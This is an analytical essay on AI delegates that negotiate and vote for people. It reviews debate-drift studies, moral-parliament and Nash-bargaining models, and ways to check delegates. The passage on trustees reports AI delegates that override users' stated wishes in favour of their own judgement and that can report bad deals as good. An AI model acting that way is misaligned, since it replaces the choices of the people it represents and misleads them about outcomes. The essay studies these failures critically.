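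Most participants agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately, though one wrote that the agent had been "steamrolled". Relative to speaking for themselves, participants liked being represented more if the researchers had made their agent less cooperative. This suggests that users would choose settings that give them more influence.

Participants' preferred budgets also moved by an average of 15.4 points after a direct discussion and 13.9 points after an agent had spoken for them. Some of this may be inconsistency, since people often answer the same question differently a few minutes later. But if discussion does change people's minds, an agent that sticks to its user's original views will sometimes produce a different outcome from the one its user would have helped reach. Anthis and colleagues let agents adjust their positions in response to good arguments, but an agent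 can't determine whether those arguments would have persuaded its user.

The experiment measured satisfaction and perceived fairness, but not whether the agents produced the budgets that the same people would have reached by taking part themselves.

### Drift during a debate

An agent may also start with the right position and lose it during the discussion. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had models write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, including their views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Agents playing these people then debated the four topics. After each round, every agent privately rated the problem's seriousness from 0 to 10.

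In some debates, a third agent had only the instruction "You are an American". Its ratings, which showed the model's default view, barely changed. The Republican and Democratic agents moved towards that default, mostly in the first round. If it was close to one party's view, the other party's agent moved a long way, and if it was in between, both moved towards the middle.

Two further results count against ordinary compromise as the explanation. When two Republican agents debated each other, they became more moderate and moved closer to the model's default, although people who talk with like-minded others often become more extreme. The researchers also changed the default by asking a partisan agent 100 questions about politics and training the small open model Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers they collected. Agents running on the retrained model then moved towards its new view, even though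 their life stories had not changed.

The second result is the stronger evidence because it comes from changing only the suspected cause. But the study used GPT-3.5 and two small open models, which are now old, and it compared the agents with general findings about human groups, not with people who had the same debates.

Later studies support parts of the finding. In a debate on climate change in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the Republican agent gradually moved towards the neutral one, while the Democratic and neutral agents stayed about where they were. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) ran 362 debates between agents that used a small Llama model and were not told to seek agreement. The similarity of their final positions averaged 0.88 after three rounds and was higher after seven. This shows convergence, but not whether it was towards the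 model's default. A measure of similar meaning may also give high scores to two texts that disagree about the same issue.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied what happens when the agents run on different models. Pairs of agents argued for and against 20 controversial proposals over 20 turns. When both agents ran on the same model, their replies ended up in a region of the embedding space characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. This also happened when the researchers gave the agents neutral roles instead of opposing ones.

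When the agents ran on different models, some influenced their partners more than others did. Claude Haiku changed little and drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Much of this influence concerns style, which may not matter by Jarrett and colleagues' standard. But if it extends to positions, how well an agent holds to a person's view could depend on which model that person chose and which models the other participants chose.

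Drift makes a delegate harder to check, because a user who reads and approves the agent's opening statement, as on Habermolt, can't tell from it where the agent will stand after ten rounds of argument. To find out whether a delegate is faithful, researchers need to measure its position at the end of a discussion as well as at the start.

### Following someone's wishes or judging their interests

So far, the aim has been for an agent to do what its user would do, but some people may instead want an agent that does what is best for them. Political theorists call a representative who follows constituents' stated wishes a delegate (a narrower meaning than in "AI delegate") and one who uses their own judgement a trustee. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgement for their opinion would be betraying them.

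Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using 100 fictional American voters, whose biographies GPT-4o had written. As a delegate, a model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers then calculated

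total = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

for each option, where u₀ is the score for the first period and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the future. The trustee voted for the option with the higher total. Suppose "yes" scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each later one, while "no" always scores 50. With α = 1, "yes" wins by 340 to 300. With α = 0.2, it loses by about 55 to 62. In a second version, the model gave each option just one short-term and one long-term score.

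The researchers also asked each model for its own view of each policy. On contested policies, such as universal healthcare and longer prison sentences, trustees that gave the most weight to the long term agreed with the model's own view more often than delegates did.

| Whose votes | Delegate agrees with the model's own view | Long-term trustee agrees |
|---|---|---|
| All voters, GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
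| All voters, Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The last five rows combine four models. Republican voters' results changed most, so a system of trustees would override some people's wishes much more than others'. The overall pattern had exceptions, such as raising the minimum wage, where Claude Sonnet's trustees agreed with the model's own view slightly less often than its delegates did.

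The voters were fictional, so nobody knows how they would have voted. The delegates may have caricatured Republicans, in which case 19% is too low and part of the apparent change comes from that error. The study also doesn't show whether the trustees' decisions would have been good for anyone.

The evidence for trustees comes from five policies on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and limits on carbon emissions. Delegates supported emission limits when acting for about 75% of voters, while long-term trustees did so for nearly all of them. Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off in which trustees make better-informed decisions where experts agree but more biased ones where experts disagree.

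But on all five of these policies, every model's own view matched the experts', so a trustee that replaced the voter's opinion with the model's would have produced the same improvement. To tell expertise from bias, researchers would need policies where experts agree and the model's default view is wrong. If trustees still moved towards the experts on those, they would be reasoning about people's interests and not just voting as the model would.

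Trustees also need a different test from delegates. A trustee that votes against its user's wishes changes the outcome on purpose, so it fails Jarrett and colleagues' standard by doing its job. Of the four standards for moral and religious traditions, the closest is what adherents would hold on reflection, but Fulay and colleagues' trustees estimated people's welfare, not what people would conclude after thinking it over. Someone might support a policy on principle even after learning that it would cost them money, but a trustee that counts only the policy's effects on that person would vote against it.

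## How a distorted delegate changes the outcome of a bargain

An AI delegate may have to bargain as well as vote, giving way on one issue in return for support on another. Philosophers have studied how delegates for different moral views could bargain like this, but they usually imagine delegates who know exactly what their side cares about. An AI delegate that is wrong about its side's priorities could accept a bad deal and report it as a good one.

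### A parliament of moral views

*Moral uncertainty* (Bostrom, 2009) proposed an imaginary parliament for someone who doesn't know which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Suppose someone gives 10% probability to utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total happiness, and 90% to egoism, the view that people should look after themselves. The utilitarian delegates can concede almost everything in exchange for the one thing they care about most. The person might then donate some income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly.

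Delegates with few votes can secure what matters most to the view they represent only if they have its priorities right. Otherwise, they will use those votes on an issue that matters less to it.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea with a voting rule that encourages compromise. The option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates believe that an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to make concessions to a small minority. In one example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 consider only human welfare and want the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. Another 30 also count pigs but not clams and want the linguine, 10 count all animals and want the curry, and 20 forbid pork but accept either of the other dishes.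 Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

They acknowledge that most voting systems give voters a reason to misrepresent their preferences, but they say we can stipulate that this doesn't happen because the delegates are imaginary. A real AI delegate may be inaccurate whatever we stipulate.

Real people with different moral views can also bargain. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both like.

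The deal can still work if each donor thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would then see the original donations, taken together, as equivalent to $500 for their own cause, so they should prefer the deal if a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for the cause. Suppose Rebecca thinks it does 40% as much good. The $2,000 for Oxfam is then worth $800 to her, and she should accept. A delegate that caricatures her as caring about little except guns might use 20% instead, value the Oxfam donation at $400, and refuse.

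Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers such trades on a much larger scale. It suggests that very capable AI delegates could spend a lot of time looking for deals that benefit everyone. Some of these deals might involve "hybrid goods", which satisfy two views at once. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could agree to create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Such a deal is possible only if the delegates describe both ideals correctly.

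### The Nash solution

Bostrom left the bargaining procedure open. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, fill the gap with the Nash solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if there is no deal. For each possible deal, one calculates how much each party gains over the disagreement point and multiplies the gains together. The Nash solution is the deal with the largest product. For two parties, the product is

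(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂,

where u is the value of the deal to a party, d is the value of having no deal, and p is the party's bargaining weight. In a moral parliament, the weight is the probability of the theory. If the weights are equal, the exponents make no difference and can be left out.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with three options. One is worth 1 to the first party and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to each. With a disagreement point of zero and equal weights, the Nash solution is the option with the highest product of the two parties' values. That product is 0 for each extreme option and 0.49 for the compromise. Tossing a coin between the extremes would be worth 0.5 to each party, for a product of 0.25, so the compromise is the Nash solution.

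Greaves points out in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* that multiplying all of one party's values by the same number doesn't change which deal wins. A delegate therefore gains nothing by claiming that every issue is ten times as important as it is. Newberry and Ord make a similar point about their parliament, where a theory can't gain influence by treating every decision as a matter of life and death. The outcome does depend on how a delegate weighs one issue against another, which caricature distorts.

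Distortion has less effect when there is only one issue. Greaves imagines someone who gives 90% probability to the view that eating meat is fine and 10% to the view that it is seriously wrong. The Nash solution is a 90% chance of eating meat, however wrong eating meat is on the second view. The delegates have nothing else to trade, so exaggerating how wrong it is doesn't change the outcome.

When there are two issues, the delegates can trade. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping local homeless people. She gives equal credence to a utilitarian theory and common-sense morality. Under the utilitarian theory, the donation matters 19 times as much as the choice about killing, and under common-sense morality the ratio is reversed. If the delegates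 bargain over each issue separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. If they bargain over both together, Jenny lets two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 under both theories on a scale from −10 to 10.

Errors about the disagreement point also matter, because a party that would do fairly well without a deal can hold out for more. If two parties with equal weights divide something worth 1 in total, and no deal would leave one party with d and the other with nothing, the first party gets

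(1 + d) ÷ 2.

If both sides would really get nothing without a deal, each receives 0.5. But a delegate that believes its side would have 0.4 without one gets 0.7, and a delegate that believes its side would have −0.4 gets only 0.3. For moral theories inside one person's head, it isn't obvious what "no deal" would mean, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss several possibilities. In a trade between people, there is a real default, though each party has to take the other's word for what they would otherwise have done.

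Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was a worse guide to moral uncertainty than averaging the theories' values, weighted by each theory's probability. In the 2024 published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they call the question open. The Nash solution can still serve as a simple model of what competent bargainers would agree on, since several plausible bargaining procedures lead to it.

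### A delegate that exaggerates

In a simple model, two religious communities, one northern and one southern, are dividing a forest and a stretch of coast, each of which can be split in any proportion. Each community gives the forest and the coast weights that add up to 1, so getting all the land would be worth 1 to it. The communities have equal bargaining power, and if they don't agree, both get nothing. The results below are calculated from this model, not observed in AI delegates.

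Both communities give the forest a weight of 0.4 and the coast 0.6. With accurate delegates, each gets land worth 0.5. But most of what outsiders write about the northern community concerns its forest shrines, so its AI delegate claims weights of 0.9 for the forest and 0.1 for the coast.

The Nash solution now gives the northern community the whole forest and the southern community the whole coast, for a product of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The northern delegate reports a value of 0.9, but by its real weights the northern community gets 0.4 instead of 0.5, while the southern community gets 0.6. The two communities want the same things, so they had nothing to gain from trade, but the caricature made it look as if they did.

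The table shows what happens when the northern delegate claims other weights and the southern delegate remains accurate.

| Weight claimed for the forest | What the northern community gets | Its real value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Five-sixths of the coast | 0.50 |
| 0.4 (accurate) | Land worth half the total | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | The forest and one-eleventh of the coast | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | The forest | 0.40 |
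| 0.9 | The forest | 0.40 |

A mild caricature can do as much harm as an extreme one, since a claim of 0.5 does as much damage as a claim of 0.9. The direction of the error also matters. Exaggerating the importance of the coast does not harm the northern community, because the southern delegate also wants the coast and makes the northern delegate settle for part of it.

A different bargaining rule doesn't necessarily reduce the damage. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention as an alternative, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. Under that rule, the delegate that claims 0.9 gets about 77% of the forest and nothing else, an outcome really worth only 0.31.

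A better starting position doesn't protect the community either. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version of internal bargaining in which each theory's agent receives a share of the person's resources before the bargaining begins. Suppose each community starts with half the forest and half the coast, worth 0.5 to each. The northern delegate trades its half of the coast for most of the southern half of the forest and ends with about 90% of the forest, which is worth 0.36 to the northern community. A party that bargains freely should never end up worse off than without a deal, but only if it knows what the deal is worth to it.

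In this model, a delegate can sometimes help its community by sounding more like the other side, whereas exaggerating its community's preferences isn't a useful tactic. Suppose the northern community really gives the forest 0.6 and the coast 0.4, while the southern community's weights are still 0.4 and 0.6. With accurate delegates, each community gets its favourite and scores 0.6. If the northern delegate instead claims weights of 0.45 for the forest and 0.55 for the coast, it gets the forest plus one-eleventh of the coast, as compensation for giving up most of the coast it claims to want. The northern community's real score rises to 0.64, and the southern community's falls to 0.55. In the budget experiments by Anthis and colleagues, people whose agents exaggerated did gain some influence, but those groups reached their decisions through discussion, which may reward stubbornness in a way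 that the Nash solution doesn't.

### A delegate that speaks only for the majority

Now suppose that 60% of the northern community give the forest a weight of 0.9 and the coast 0.1, and the other 40% reverse those weights. The southern community weights the two equally. The northern community will own its land jointly, so each faction judges everything the community receives.

A delegate that answers as a typical member voices only the majority's view. It gets the whole forest, which is worth 0.9 to the majority and 0.1 to the minority. If each faction instead had its own sub-delegate, with bargaining weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to the southern delegate's 1, the northern community would get five-eighths of the forest and three-eighths of the coast, worth 0.6 to the majority and 0.4 to the minority. The southern community gets land worth 0.5 either way, so it has no reason to notice or object if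 the northern delegate leaves out the minority.

| Who speaks for the northern community | Majority | Minority | Average northern member | Southern community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One delegate with the majority's weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| One delegate with the members' average weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Sub-delegates with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Sub-delegates with a weight of 1 each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

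A delegate can report the average accurately and still represent the minority badly, because the conditional mean contains no information about the factions. In the second row, the delegate reports the average northern member's weights exactly, 0.58 for the forest and 0.42 for the coast. It still asks for the forest, and the minority still gets 0.1.

However, the average member does better with the single delegate (0.58) than with sub-delegates weighted 0.6 and 0.4 (0.52). The single delegate is therefore better by the standard Jarrett and colleagues use, which is how good the outcome is for people on average. The case for sub-delegates depends on thinking that a 40% minority should have some say even when this lowers the average. Newberry and Ord designed their voting rule partly for a similar reason, to prevent the tyranny of the majority.

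The last row shows why the sub-delegates' weights must add up to the weight of the delegate they replace. If each has a weight of 1, the northern community has twice as much bargaining power as before, and the southern community's share falls to 0.33. Any group could then gain power by claiming to have factions. With the correct weights, splitting a group into identical parts makes no difference, because

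x^0.6 × x^0.4 = x.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this clone independence. It also means that sub-delegates are useless if the model makes them all sound like the majority, since they would then reach the same deal as a single delegate.

### Delegates that sound alike

In the third case, the northern community gives the forest 0.9 and the coast 0.1, and the southern community does the reverse. With accurate delegates, each community gets the land it wants and scores 0.9.

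Suppose both delegates instead voice the model's default view, which weights the forest and the coast equally. They find no reason to trade one for the other, so they split each in half and each community gets 0.5. Both delegates report 0.5, which happens to be correct, and the deal looks fair. The loss shows up only in comparison with the deal they missed, which would have given each community 0.4 more.

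Halving both is one of several solutions in this case, because the delegates treat the forest and the coast as interchangeable. They would rate a deal just as highly if it gave the northern community the forest and the southern community the coast, or the reverse. The first of these deals would be worth 0.9 to each community, and the reverse only 0.1. The result then depends on how the delegates choose between deals they rate equally.

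Partial convergence does no harm here. Both delegates could move 80% of the way to the model's default view and still reach the best deal. The northern delegate would report weights of 0.58 and 0.42, and the southern delegate would report the reverse, so each would still ask for the land its community prefers. If only one delegate converges completely, the other's accurate weights still produce the same deal.

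These thresholds are sharp because each extra hectare in the model is worth as much as the last. If a community cared less about each additional hectare, the division would change more gradually with the delegates' weights, and smaller errors would have some effect. Trade would still depend on differences between the parties, and convergence would still hide them. Forethought makes the related point that believers who worship different gods may gain less by trading with each other than with an environmentalist, because they care about the same activity and disagree about how to do it.

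In debates simulated by Taubenfeld and colleagues, partisan agents moved towards their model's default view, so convergence is a realistic concern. But the agents were debating how serious a problem was, not negotiating how to divide something, so their drift doesn't show how much would be lost in a real bargain.

### Strong objections that become vetoes

Some people have protected values, meaning things they say they won't trade for anything. A delegate can misrepresent these people by treating a strong preference as a protected value, or the reverse.

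Views that really do contain absolute bans still leave room for trade. Ord discusses side constraints, which are rules about what a person must never do. A person can't accept a deal that requires breaking one, but none of Ord's examples of moral trade requires this. Someone who thinks it wrong to eat meat can still offer to donate to charity if a friend becomes vegetarian. In Newberry and Ord's dinner example, the 20 delegates who support an absolute ban on pork still have only 20 of the 100 votes.

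The Nash formula has trouble with absolute bans, because no finite number can represent an act that is forbidden whatever is offered in return. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that theories weigh risks in the standard way and say they don't know how to adapt the approach to theories that don't. A simple way to model a veto is to remove every deal that violates it and apply the Nash solution to the rest.

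In the example of the communities with opposite priorities, a good trade would give each 0.9. The northern community would give up its minor shrine on the coast for the forest, but its delegate says that no part of the coast may ever go to outsiders. The northern community then keeps the whole coast and gets four-ninths of the forest, worth 0.5 in total, and the southern community gets the rest of the forest, worth 0.06. The false veto lowers the value of the deal by 0.4 for the northern community and 0.84 for the southern community. In practice, the southern community might well reject such a deal.

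A false veto can also benefit the community whose delegate makes it. If both communities actually value the forest at 0.4 and the coast at 0.6, a northern delegate that declares the coast sacred gets all of it, which gives the north 0.6 instead of 0.5. People who benefit from such an error have little reason to correct it. If the southern delegate also declares the coast sacred, the coast can't be divided, and the whole agreement may collapse.

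The opposite error, treating a veto as a preference, may be worse. If the northern community would never give up the coast, a delegate that treats keeping it as a preference worth 0.1 will trade it away for the forest and report an excellent result, even though no amount of forest would make up for the loss. Developers therefore can't make a delegate safe by having it treat every firm statement as a veto, or none of them. When the delegate speaks for a tradition, how to treat such a statement also depends on whether it represents the tradition's texts or its living members.

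Overstated values could also make extortion more profitable. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. If Bob's delegate exaggerates how much he cares, it might give Alice more than he would, or concede when he would have refused.

### Parties that can't object

The northern community could discover that it had received the wrong land, but some parties to a bargain can't discover or report an error. Forethought points out that past movements against discrimination relied on the victims to protest and organise, which chickens can't do. It also discusses digital minds that someone might design never to complain, even about treatment that is bad for them. A delegate could accurately report that such a mind is content and still fail to protect its interests.

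In Kira's parliament, the animals have no delegates of their own. Delegates for moral theories that give weight to animals speak for them, and people who hold those theories can check whether the delegates state the theories correctly. But if those people are wrong about what is good for chickens, a delegate that matches their views perfectly will be wrong too, and the chickens can't correct it. Evidence about the animals themselves, such as what they choose when given alternatives, is a better check on claims about what is good for them.

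Parties with no delegate are in an even weaker position. Ord notes that a moral trade is only guaranteed to be an improvement according to the views of those who make it, and that it may make things worse according to other views. If a third community lived on the coast and had no delegate, the northern and southern delegates could divide its home between them and both calculate that they had gained. Ord thinks such harms are unlikely to outweigh the benefits of moral trade if people of all views take part, but a community without a delegate can't take part.

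A powerful majority may still protect such parties if it gives up little by doing so. Forethought argues that even if most people care little about digital minds, a minority who do care could bargain for their welfare. But this works only if the minority's delegate asks for it. In a bargain with many issues, a delegate that leaves out digital minds because its model rarely mentions them would use the minority's influence on something else.

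### Whether human spokespeople are any better

Human spokespeople distort too. A union leader may speak mainly for the most active members, and a bishop may present church teaching as the view of ordinary believers. Human negotiators also have careers and friendships to protect, and may settle for a poor deal because they are tired. An AI delegate should therefore be compared with the spokesperson the group would otherwise have, not with a perfect one. A group that can't afford a negotiator may have no spokesperson at all. In the first case, getting 0.4 from a caricatured delegate is much better than being left out and getting nothing.

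This reply is a good argument against holding AI delegates to a standard that nobody meets. It is weaker when one model speaks for several parties, because the delegates' errors may then coincide. Suppose each spokesperson has a 20% chance of losing a side's priorities completely and voicing a neutral position instead. Two human spokespeople who err independently would both do so in 4% of bargains, compared with 20% for a single model that speaks for both sides and always errs on both at once. This difference matters a great deal in the third case, where the communities lose out only when both delegates converge. Using different models for different parties would help only if the models didn't share a default view.

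The same model might also bargain for thousands of groups, so one stereotype would affect all of their agreements. But an AI delegate is much easier to test than a human negotiator, because a developer can erase its memory of the talks and start again with different priorities as often as necessary.

### Checks on a delegate

The simplest check is to ask the people the delegate represents. Before the bargain, a sample of the northern community could divide 100 points between the forest and the coast without seeing the delegate's weights. In the first case, they would give the forest about 40 points, which would show that the delegate's weight of 0.9 is far too high. They should also say which concessions they would refuse whatever they were offered in return. Their answers should cover specific offers, since people may call something sacred and still accept a lease or a shared right of access.

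Adherents should also review the final deal, but whether they find an error depends on what they are asked. They could be asked whether they would prefer the other side's share. In the caricature case, the northern community would, because its own land is worth 0.4 to it and the southern community's land is worth 0.6. In the convergence case, each community has half of everything, so neither would want to swap and the question would not reveal the error. To find it, reviewers would have to see several possible deals, including some that the delegates rejected.

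A majority vote among adherents would also fail to detect flattening, because the 60% of the northern community who are delighted with the forest would outvote the rest. Reviewers' answers need to be reported separately for each faction. Where the factions differ sharply, sub-delegates can represent them in the bargain, but someone must first find out which factions exist and how large they are. Asking a model to list them could reintroduce the flattening. A survey is safer and would also show whether each sub-delegate really differs from the majority's sub-delegate.

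Developers can also rerun the bargain with different weights to see how much the outcome depends on them, but testing only a narrow range can be misleading. In the first case, lowering the weight the delegate claims for the forest from 0.9 to 0.8 or 0.7 doesn't change the deal, so the wrong result looks robust. The deal changes only when that weight falls below 0.5. The range should therefore include the weights that adherents gave, and those of any faction large enough to matter.

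When the delegates converge, tiny changes in their weights have a large effect. If the weights move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.51 and 0.49 in opposite directions, each community gets either its favourite land or its least favourite, depending on which delegate moves which way. Such a jump is a sign that the delegates were indifferent between very different deals, so someone should ask the communities which they prefer.

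Developers should also vary which issues the delegates discuss together. In Jenny's case, combining two decisions replaced a pair of coin tosses with a deal that both theories rated highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a weakness of the Nash approach that the outcome depends on how the issues are grouped, because any grouping short of all the decisions a person will ever face seems arbitrary. This dependence also means that an AI delegate's portrayal may be harmless on a single issue but harmful once there is something to trade, so the delegate needs to be checked again when another issue is added.
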